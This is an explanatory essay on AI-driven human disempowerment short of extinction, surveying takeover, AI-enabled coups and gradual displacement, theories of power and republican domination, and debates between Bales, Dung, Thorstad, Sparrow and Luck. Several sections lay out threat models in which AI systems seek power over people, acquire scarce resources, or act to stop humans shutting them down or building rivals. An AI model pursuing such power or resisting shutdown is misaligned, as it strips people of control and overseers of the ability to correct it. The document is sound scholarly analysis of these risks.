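# Human disempowerment by AI without extinction: criteria, gradual displacement and measurement

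## Surviving without control: the background

Human disempowerment by AI is the loss by humans of the ability to command resources, shape outcomes or run their own lives. It can happen without anyone dying. In a hypothetical town some decades from now, everyone eats well, the clinic cures almost every illness, and there is more entertainment than anyone could get through in a lifetime. But AI systems run the power grid, the courts and the firms, and no resident understands those systems well enough to change what they do. The town council still meets, but when it votes to move a road, the road isn't moved. Residents can choose their food and their friends, but they have no say in how the town works, and people in the next town are in the same position.

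Some people who build AI expect roughly this kind of world. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who foresaw the permanent disempowerment of humanity under a (hopefully benevolent) AI. He did not prefer that outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everybody dies. People in San Francisco's AI circles use the term "handover" for a future in which humans live on as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Teslo finds this closer to a dystopia than a utopia, and cannot see how most of humanity would get to consent to it.

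By late 2026 AI systems answer questions and carry out tasks, and people have begun to hand them parts of ordinary life. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News, 19 October 2026) names digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and describes new ones arriving almost daily. Landymore observes in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) that students give their homework to ChatGPT and programmers have Claude write their code. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco think AI systems that improve themselves may be only months away. The CBS News report is about disempowerment, so the question has reached the general press.

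### Catastrophe without extinction

People who put odds on "doom" mean different things by it. Some mean literal human extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Philosophers have a more exact term, existential catastrophe, which goes back to Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) used the term "existential risk" for a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become. If either of these happens, it is an existential catastrophe.

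There are two reasons not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. The first, given by Greaves in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction would be catastrophic. The second is that a species can lose its future and go on living. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In "flawed realization", it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In "subsequent ruination", a good start later goes permanently wrong. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists extinction,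 a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation stands but has locked itself into a terrible form with little or no value.

If the whole world permanently became like the town with the powerless council, the nearest categories would be flawed realization and unrecoverable dystopia. Neither fits well, because both depend on how much value the future holds. Bostrom counts a future as dismal only if it achieves a small part of the value it could have had, and he grants that applying the label takes a value judgement. Someone who thinks long, pleasant lives under wise machines are very good could deny that any catastrophe had happened. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions of disempowerment "could look like a utopia".

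By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. Under that definition, a future that conscious machines ran very well might not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans survived but had lost all influence over it. Whether people are disempowered and whether an existential catastrophe has occurred can therefore have different answers, and the first is mostly a question of fact.

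*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis dated 8 October 2026, distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. It defines the last as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people could still be numerous and prosperous at that point. For them, meaningful influence requires that people can in practice, through their institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but not that anyone supervise every machine.

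They describe the state of the world with three quantities: biological survival, civilisational capacity, and human agency, the last running from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The imagined town would do very well on survival and capacity and have an agency score near 0. This separation also affects how one adds up risk. Let E be the event that any of the three endpoints occurs, and C the event of a civilisation-scale disaster that AI brings about. Then

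P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term includes gradual disempowerment that happens without any disaster. Anyone who considers only disasters when estimating existential risk therefore assumes, even if unintentionally, that such disempowerment is impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scheme is limited. Their agency quantity has no calibrated scale or threshold, and it leaves open which decisions matter and how influence is spread among people. The scheme places disempowerment in relation to other outcomes, but nobody could use it as it stands to tell whether a given society had been disempowered.

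### Three routes to the same condition

The route with the largest literature is AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power from humans. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) lays out the case for taking it seriously. AI systems may come to outperform people in many domains, outnumber them, and be built into armies and economies. Some of these systems will probably choose actions because the actions promote a goal. Money, technology and control help with almost any goal, and having more of them usually helps more, so systems with very different goals might all seek a great deal of power. Ensuring that their goals include respect for human flourishing is an unsolved technical problem. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini) calls this the Problem of Power-Seeking. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung) draws the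 strongest conclusion from it. Dung argues that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so would serve a wide range of misaligned goals, and that if AI both tries and is able to by 2100, humanity will be disempowered by 2100. Bales is more doubtful. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he points out that showing AI systems will gain power does not by itself show that humans will lose it, which needs a further argument.

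A small group of people could also use AI to seize power over everyone else. The AI would not have to be misaligned, since it might do exactly what its owners tell it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or carry it out badly. A group whose AI systems did that work would need far fewer people to cooperate. Bales mentions this possibility but focuses on AI takeover, while 80,000 Hours lists AI-enabled coups as a related concern.

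The remaining route is gradual disempowerment, a term from the researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors. AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, and people lose influence as they lose these roles. 80,000 Hours sketches a scenario in which a financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, politicians with AI advisers win elections, and competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, while officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. The AI systems follow instructions throughout. Landymore quotes Kulveit as saying that the process "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme". It is very unclear how likely all this is. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain, and mentions the possible reply that advanced AI would help people avoid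 this danger if they avoid its others.

Whether people have lost power depends on the condition they end up in, not on how they got there. A town council that cannot move a road is no better off because the town bought its AI systems instead of losing a war to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this view. It compares Bales, who writes about seizure, with Kulveit and colleagues, who write about slow replacement, and finds in both much the same idea of humans losing control over what they want. It also argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, the independence of those systems does not settle whether people have lost power either.

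The way humans lose power matters when it affects whether the outcome counts as disempowerment. If one person used AI to rule everybody else, nearly every human alive would have lost power. But one of the three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes is the loss of influence by humanity as a species, and his wording counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. Humanity would therefore not be disempowered under that definition, which is a good reason to ask which humans a claim of disempowerment is about.

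Gradual replacement is harder to recognize as disempowerment than a violent takeover. People already delegate decisions, for instance to pilots and pension funds, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that delegation alone is not disempowerment so long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. After thirty years of sensible-looking purchases of AI systems, someone would have to check whether people still had these.

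### Power-to and power-over

Disempowerment is a loss of power, and "power" has at least two meanings that are easy to confuse. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic account of one of them, power-over, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if left alone. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. Dahl measures the professor's power over Jones in this matter as the difference between the two probabilities, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

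Dahl's measure does not depend on what the powerful party intends, so in principle an AI system could have power over people without seeking it. But Dahl deliberately limited his definition to relations among people and human groups, so applying it to AI systems is a choice to extend it. The extension seems reasonable, since the calculation is the same if a machine makes the threat.

Power-to is the capacity to do or achieve a range of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Hanna Pitkin, who traced the word "power" to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. It also cites Peter Morriss, who treats power as a disposition that people have whether or not they ever use it. A woman with a driving licence, a working car and a free weekend has the power to drive to the sea, even if she stays at home.

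Power-over does not always disempower the person subject to it. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where. The players have agreed to this power and it serves their skills, careers and wellbeing, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. For Bales, power over people becomes a problem when it is illegitimate. People can also lose power-to without anyone gaining power over them. If a landslide destroys the only road to the coast, the woman with the car can no longer drive to the sea.

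Theorists disagree about how power-over relates to power-to. Allen and Steven Lukes treat power-over as a kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two are different concepts and that combining them is a mistake. Both notions are necessary here, whichever view is right. A successful AI takeover would give AI systems power over people, since they could make people act against their wishes. Gradual disempowerment could look more like the landslide, and an observer who checked only who was giving orders to whom might find nothing wrong while people lost their capacities.

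### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Losses of power also differ in extent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* takes a distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment from Kulveit and colleagues.

In relative disempowerment, humans stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose every household's real income triples over thirty years, while the wealth that AI systems manage for their own firms' growth increases a thousandfold. Household spending becomes a tiny share of total demand, so families' choices have very little effect on what the economy builds, where it builds, or how it uses land.

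In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Suppose the same firms then outbid households for land and electricity, until families cannot heat their homes or afford food. These families would be worse off than their parents, as well as less important than the machines.

Relative disempowerment does not have to turn into absolute disempowerment. A generous and stable arrangement might keep people comfortable for a very long time, but their comfort would depend on AI systems continuing to provide for them. In the town with the powerless council, residents have all the food and medicine they need, but if the AI systems stopped supplying them, the council could do no more about that than it could about the road.

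## Three kinds of lost power

The residents of the town with the powerless council can live well but cannot move a road, so they have kept one kind of power and lost another. Bales makes a finer distinction between three forms of human disempowerment, and a group can suffer any one of them without the other two.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

For Bales, domination means that someone has illegitimate power over you. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests it matters whether the holder could use it against your interests or without having to respond to them. Suppose an AI system runs the pension scheme at a port and tells the dockers they will lose their pensions unless they spend every Saturday labelling data for it. If they give in, the system dominates them, but they haven't lost power in the other two ways, because they still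 have homes, families and decent wages, and human governments still decide the large questions.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives of their own, such as by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. For example, AI-run mines licensed by a human parliament could pump out a valley's groundwater until the wells fail. The AIs running the mines would have no use for the valley's farmers and no means of making them do anything. Humans would still steer civilisation, since parliament could revoke the licence, but the farmers couldn't grow food or afford to leave.

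Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. In one version, the AI systems leave Earth alone out of self-interest, because humans hold highly destructive weapons that are well protected against a first strike. People on Earth would live well and take no orders from machines, but they would have almost no say in what the galactic civilisation did. Bales grants that some would refuse to call this disempowerment, since these people can still build a flourishing society, and he leaves the matter somewhat open. At least in relative terms, though, they would have lost nearly all their influence over civilisation.

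An AI system could also have power over people and never use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts this as domination too, and Robert Sparrow applies the idea to AI. Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would dominate people in this way if they became very capable and numerous and controlled armies and economies, though they might not if some of them built institutions that protected humans from the rest. He therefore concentrates on the harder question of whether AI systems would actively use illegitimate power over people.

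### Why the simple argument fails

It is tempting to think that if AI gains power, humans must lose it. Written out, the argument is:

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So humans will lose power.

Bales calls the property in line 2 the "dual nature" of power. He avoids the term "zero-sum" because it would require a common scale on which gains and losses cancel out. Line 3 also needs the assumption that the losers would include humans and not only, say, animals, which is plausible if AI gains power on a large scale.

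The usual case for line 1 relies on a definition of power from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report on whether misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report defines power as, roughly, whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives" in their environment. The instrumental convergence thesis is the expectation that AI systems with very different goals would therefore all seek power. But this definition describes power-to, the ability to achieve objectives, and doesn't require a second party to lose anything.

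The leading mathematical work on AI power-seeking, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, also treats power as power-to. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that only wanted to save the whales would have reason to seek this kind of power.

Power-to has no dual nature. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover. Domination does have a dual nature, because nobody can dominate without there being someone to dominate. (Bales at one point says this of power-over in general, but his own example of the honourable coach shows that it is true only of the illegitimate kind.)

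Line 2 is false if "power" means power-to throughout the argument. If it means domination throughout, line 2 is true, but the instrumental convergence thesis no longer directly supports line 1. The argument looks convincing only to someone who switches meanings between the lines. A repaired version would have to show either that AI systems would come to dominate people, or that people would lose power-to because AI systems gained it.

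### Control of labour and removal of threats

Bales gives two reasons why an AI system that wanted only power-to might also want power over people. It could direct their physical and intellectual work towards its own goals. It could also stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. In both cases power-over is a means to power-to, so the argument no longer depends on confusing the two.

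Power-over obtained in this way is not necessarily domination. Suppose the AI system pays people well to work for it. Amy Allen points to two views of when power over someone is domination. On the first, it is domination unless the holder exercises it for that person's benefit. On the second, it is not domination if the person in fact benefits. An AI system that was indifferent to its well-paid employees would dominate them on the first view but not on the second. Many human employers would presumably also dominate their employees on the first view. Bales leans towards that view and adds that one must then weigh the harm of domination against the benefits.

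How much else people would lose depends heavily on the AI system's goal. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One has the narrowly scoped goal of advising, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade. The other has the broadly scoped goal of making as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. The narrow system has little reason to control civilisation. Even if it needed to protect itself from people, it might only have to keep a few dangerous technologies away from them, as governments already do. A system that pursued a broad goal as far as possible might extract as much work from people as it could, treat even slight interference as a threat, and try to use all of civilisation's resources for its goal. People could then be incapacitated and disenfranchised as well as dominated.

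Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals. Thorstad is more sceptical. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might similarly find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Anyone predicting existential catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments from misalignment nor Turner's theorems establish this. A system could be misaligned without being very dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalued green tea.

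This is a fair demand, but some of Thorstad's own evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question does little to show what a much more capable system would do when acting on its own with something to gain.

The arguments from labour and threats also depend on AI capabilities falling within a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't gain power over humanity. A very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from people, so it would have little reason to control them. If capabilities grow fairly continuously, AI systems should pass through the zone, though perhaps only briefly, and they might leave people alone afterwards. Or the zone might not exist, because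 any system able to overpower humanity would no longer need people. Capabilities could also be uneven, so that a system is good enough at strategy to seize power but still needs people to repair its power stations.

Finally, both arguments are most straightforward if AI systems would gain more by force than by trade. Countries sometimes go to war for what another country produces, but they often buy it instead, since war is expensive and even the stronger side can lose. An AI system that attacked people could expect them to retaliate, including with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several AI systems were competing for power, humans might ally with some against others.

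Trade also gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. But research that Bales cites found that trade among many parties can make war more likely, because each depends less on any one partner. So although a world with many AI systems might offer humans more allies, trade might protect them less. Peaceful trade can also be a way of gaining power over others, as critics say of China's Belt and Road Initiative. Bales thinks this could happen with AI, but that showing it would take a more complicated argument.

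### Scarce resources and side effects

AI systems could also disempower people without seeking power over them, by acquiring resources that people need. Gaining resources doesn't always deprive others, since a new mining technology can leave everyone with more metal, but it can when the supply is limited or when stealing is easier than producing. If AI systems took enough of the land or energy, people could no longer build decent lives, and if they took nearly everything, people could no longer shape civilisation either.

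This argument requires either AI systems with broadly scoped goals or a very large number of systems, because a few systems with modest goals would need only modest resources. It doesn't need the Goldilocks zone, because it applies whether or not people are useful or dangerous. It also doesn't require that AI systems gain more by force than by trade, since families can lose their land to a higher bidder. Its most extreme version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people consist of atoms that an AI could use for something else. Bales finds this chilling but says it relies on disputable assumptions.

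Using power-to can also hurt people, even when nobody is competing for anything. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that whoever plants trees or poisons forests changes the conditions under which others live. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the same environment. When the assistant could intervene directly and pursued what it inferred to be its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated environments, compared with 27% when it tried to maximise its user's empowerment. Greater capability did not always make things worse for the bystander. These are toy worlds, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real economy, but the simulations show that an assistant can disempower someone without having any goal that concerns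 them.

Bales concludes that AI empowerment could lead to human disempowerment in several ways, but that the most radical forms require extremely strong AI empowerment. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment would be relatively strong if AI systems were radically more capable than humans and pursued broad goals without limit, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom envisage, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Bales wrote in April 2024, and progress since then bears on his claims about capability. But more capable systems need not have broader goals, and capability alone does not show that they would do better by fighting than by trading.

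### Gradual change

Bales's conclusion is about takeover, so it offers no reassurance about gradual disempowerment. He mentions the possibility that AI could spread into so many areas that people can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it, but he sets it aside.

Gradual disempowerment mostly doesn't depend on the claims that Bales finds most doubtful. It doesn't require any AI system to have a broadly scoped goal. In his notes, Bales concedes that many systems with narrow goals, each using a little power or taking a few resources, could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, and he compares them to locusts stripping a field. He leaves this possibility out because analysing how so many systems would interact would take a separate paper. Force also doesn't have to work better than trade, since gradual replacement can happen entirely through purchases and contracts.

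The middle range of capability, where AI systems outgrow their need for human workers, has opposite effects on the risk in the two cases. In the argument from labour, the systems lose a reason to control people, so disempowerment becomes less likely. In the gradual case, the danger becomes serious at this point, because people whose work nobody needs have lost one of their main sources of influence. Someone considering only the takeover argument could therefore be reassured to see human labour becoming worthless.

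Carlsmith also argues that disempowerment does not require a single AI ruler. Chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Carlsmith is writing about misaligned systems that seek power, but the comparison applies equally well to many obedient ones.

None of this shows that gradual disempowerment is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the process into three steps: important decisions are transferred to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and people lose any realistic way to restore it. They ask for a separate argument for each step. Evidence that people are delegating more decisions to AI supports only the first.

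### Keeping extinction separate

Some definitions of disempowerment include extinction. Leonard Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, including extinction. If humans survive, they are in a position like that of chimpanzees, with AI systems forming goals independently of human wishes and deciding how people live.

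Dung's argument has five premises. First, by 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it. Second, if humanity can build such AI, someone will. Third, if someone does, some of it will be misaligned. Fourth, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so would remove a source of interference and free up resources. Fifth, if AI with this capability tries, it will succeed. The fifth premise is almost true by definition, since Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried.

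The argument is valid, so its conclusion is at least as likely as all five premises being true together. If each of the first four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, and the fifth is certain, the conclusion has at least a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of being true.

But 41% of what? Let D be disempowerment in Dung's sense and X be extinction. Then

P(D) = P(X) + P(D and not X).

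Two people could agree with Dung's conclusion even if one put 40 of the 41 percentage points on extinction and the other put only 1 there. They would still disagree about almost everything that matters for deciding what to do. For example, shelters and food stores might reduce the chance of extinction, but they wouldn't give survivors any say in how the world is run. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because killing everyone would be a simple way for AI to prevent interference. That reasoning doesn't help estimate how likely humanity is to end up comfortable but powerless.

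The two outcomes also need different evidence. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt, while anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the survivors could never regain their influence.

Using "disempowerment" for both disenfranchisement and extinction also makes it harder to see how the first could cause the second. Bales notes that disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because people who want humanity to continue would no longer be making the decisions.

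Carlsmith treats the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity as a separate premise from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put the chance of the whole scenario happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Separating the premises is useful because many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe, an argument Thorstad attributes to Bales. For example, if every worker on Earth had to give up Saturdays, as the dockers did, that alone would not destroy humanity's future.

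Carlsmith also restricts his worry to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right if people choose it knowingly. Their consent could make the AI systems' power legitimate, as the players' consent does for the coach's power, and then there would be no domination. But if people had handed over all their influence on civilisation, they would still be disenfranchised, even with their consent.

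## Arbitrary power and the benevolent ruler

Bales leaves mostly open what makes power over people illegitimate. Republicans have a more definite answer. (The word here refers to a tradition of political thought, running from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American founders, in which freedom means having no master.) Pettit set out three conditions for domination in 1997, and Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, builds his case against friendly AI on them. One party dominates another to the extent that

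1. it is able to interfere
2. arbitrarily
3. with some of the choices open to the other.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Suppose an AI system runs the railways, and a woman wants to take Friday's train to see her brother. The system could refuse to sell her a ticket, charge her ten times the usual fare, or tell her falsely that the line has flooded.

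Pettit reserves the term "domination" for power over a person's basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. Power over trivial choices doesn't count, so the railway system would not dominate the passenger if it could only pick the advertisements on the platform.

### Power that nobody uses

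The first condition is about what a party can do, even if it never does it. Republicans differ here from those who understand freedom as non-interference, such as Isaiah Berlin. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it, so the doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control. A railway system that could refuse anyone a ticket has standby control over every passenger, even if it has never refused one.

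The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two traditional cases against the non-interference view. In one, a slave with a fairly well-meaning master learns to read the master's moods and stay on his good side. The master interferes less and less, so on the non-interference view the slave grows freer. In the other, a colony that its empire mostly ignores rebels and wins independence. Its new government passes more laws than the empire did, so on the same view the colonists seem to have lost some freedom. Republicans reject both conclusions because the master still has the same legal power over the slave, and the empire could have ended its neglect whenever it liked. People living under a powerful AI might similarly learn to phrase requests so that it nearly always granted them. They would get more of what they wanted but would be no freer in the republican sense.

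Critics since William Paley in 1785 have replied that non-domination is just a secure expectation of non-interference. On this view, if there is only a one in a billion chance that the railway system will ever refuse a passenger a ticket, it is hard to see what else the passenger could want. Republican theorists answer that improving the master's character and reducing the master's power can both lower the chance of interference, but only reducing the master's power makes anyone freer. This shows that the two ideas differ, but not that the difference matters when the chance is tiny, and it will probably not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes.

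People also want more from a political order than non-domination. If a community regulated every detail of life strictly by known, non-arbitrary rules, its members would be free of arbitrary power but would have little choice.

Pettit adds that a party has the power to interfere only if it knows it has the means to do so, while the people under that power need not know about it. People could therefore live under an AI system's domination for years without noticing. But a system that controlled the power grid without understanding its position over the people who depended on it would arguably be more like a landslide blocking a road than a master.

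### Three tests of arbitrary power

Power can be arbitrary even when it is predictable, since a slave who learns to predict a master perfectly is still a slave. Republican political theorists have proposed three main tests for whether power is arbitrary.

Under Pettit's 1997 interest test, power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people it affects, "according to their own judgements". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a version by Samuel Arnold and John Harris that replaces those interests with what is good for everyone as citizens. The political theorist Frank Lovett objects that this turns domination into a general question about the common good. People also disagree about the common good, so some will experience any power exercised in its name as the imposition of someone else's will.

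Lovett's *What counts as arbitrary power?* defends a different conception, a rule test. Power is non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. Lovett imagines a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but its power over everyone else has become less arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett was once willing to say that even apartheid might have ceased to be domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, which many people will find hard to accept. His later work claims more modestly that any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices can reduce domination.

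Pettit's later view is that power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return them that evening, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions. This control test is harder to apply to a large country, where a single citizen controls almost nothing. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share equally in controlling the state.

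### One well-run country

Suppose an AI system sets the taxes, allocates the hospital beds and grants the building permits in a country, and does all this so well that incomes and life expectancy rise every year. Whether its power is arbitrary depends on what, if anything, stands behind the good results. Here are four possibilities:

- Goodwill: the system happens to care about the population, and nothing makes it do so.
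- Fixed purpose: its engineers have made it unable to do anything except serve people's interests as people themselves see them. But they keep this purpose secret, and nobody can appeal against a decision.
- Legal code: a published code governs every decision, and independent courts can enforce it against the system. The authors of the code favoured the coast over the inland regions, and nobody can amend it.
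- Popular control: citizens can challenge any decision, change the system's goals by vote under published procedures, and switch it off. Sometimes they vote for things that harm them, such as cutting the vaccination budget.

| Arrangement | Interest test | Rule test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Fixed purpose | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
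| Legal code | Arbitrary, at least inland | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Popular control | Depends on who judges people's interests | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary |

A ruler's goodwill is not enough to pass any of the three tests, because each requires something that binds the ruler. If the interest test required only that decisions in fact serve people, a benevolent ruler would pass, but so would the kindly slave owner. The system with a fixed purpose might also pass the rule test if the engineers published the purpose and people could verify it, since Lovett allows publicly known goals to count as constraints. The system under popular control passes the interest test if people's own judgements determine their interests. It may fail if the standard is what is really good for them, because it has to carry out the vote on vaccinations.

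The control test fits the idea of lost power best. Under the legal code, the residents are no more able to change how their country works than the town council was to move its road. Rules are still worth having even if they return no power to the residents, because an inland farmer who knows what the system may do to her can plan around it.

### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, with luck they might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI is coming and that its makers manage to make it friendly. He argues that people would still be unfree, because the AI could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. He considers three possible solutions.

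Sparrow rejects the simplest objection, which is that an AI's power might not count as domination if it interfered only for people's good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because interference that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

Sparrow sees some merit in having the AI consult people and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does under a parliament, but thinks listening isn't enough, because a government's power must also be "hostage to reason". When the government fails to convince citizens, they must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The literature on superintelligence generally assumes that a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to check or overthrow it.

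The remaining possibility is that designers hardwire the AI so that it never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that an AI able to harm people if it wanted to would still dominate them. People would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with that limit would even be an agent. Hardwiring its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might differ from people's actual interests.

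Sparrow also argues from Pettit's eyeball test, under which people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Because the reason must be a good one, Pettit explains, someone with secure rights who is simply timid still counts as free, while someone without them who is merely defiant does not. Sparrow thinks nobody could pass the test with a superintelligence. People would have an incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

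Sparrow moves too quickly here from unequal intelligence to unequal standing. The eyeball test is about power to interfere, and people look cleverer people in the eye every day. He therefore needs the further claim that a superintelligence would turn its intelligence into power that nobody could check. He takes this claim from Bostrom and Yudkowsky without arguing for it himself. If people could keep a very intelligent system in check, his argument would not apply to it.

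There is some reason to doubt that they could. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of governance have always presumed that governors and governed have comparable cognitive abilities, and argues that the theories depend on this unstated assumption. Without it, a formal right to overrule an authority may be of little use, because people may be unable to follow what the authority is doing. For example, a parliament might have a veto over an AI system's budget, but the veto would be of very little use if the budget ran to a million pages and the vote was due in an hour.

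### God as a friendly superintelligence

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, responds by applying the argument to a different ruler. His reply goes as follows:

1. According to Sparrow, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want one to exist.
2. Now put God in the place of the AI. Luck borrows a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne: a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and for those reasons perfectly good.
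3. Sparrow's reasons all carry over. God's goodness is not under human control, people could not overthrow God even if God consulted them, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.
4. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also wish that God did not exist.
5. People who want God to exist, whether or not they believe it, must therefore reject one of the premises.
6. They can reject the first one. We should want to be optimally free, which means as free as possible while leaving room for the right kind of ruler to override us for the right reasons.

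Luck supports the last step with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people create technologies that make them decadent and fearful, until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

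Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. He uses the comparison only to argue that domination is sometimes permissible, and does not claim that adults are like children in every relevant way. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

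### What each side has to give up

Luck objects to the premise that people should want to be completely free, not to the claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate them. The two philosophers therefore agree that people would have lost power but disagree about whether that would be bad.

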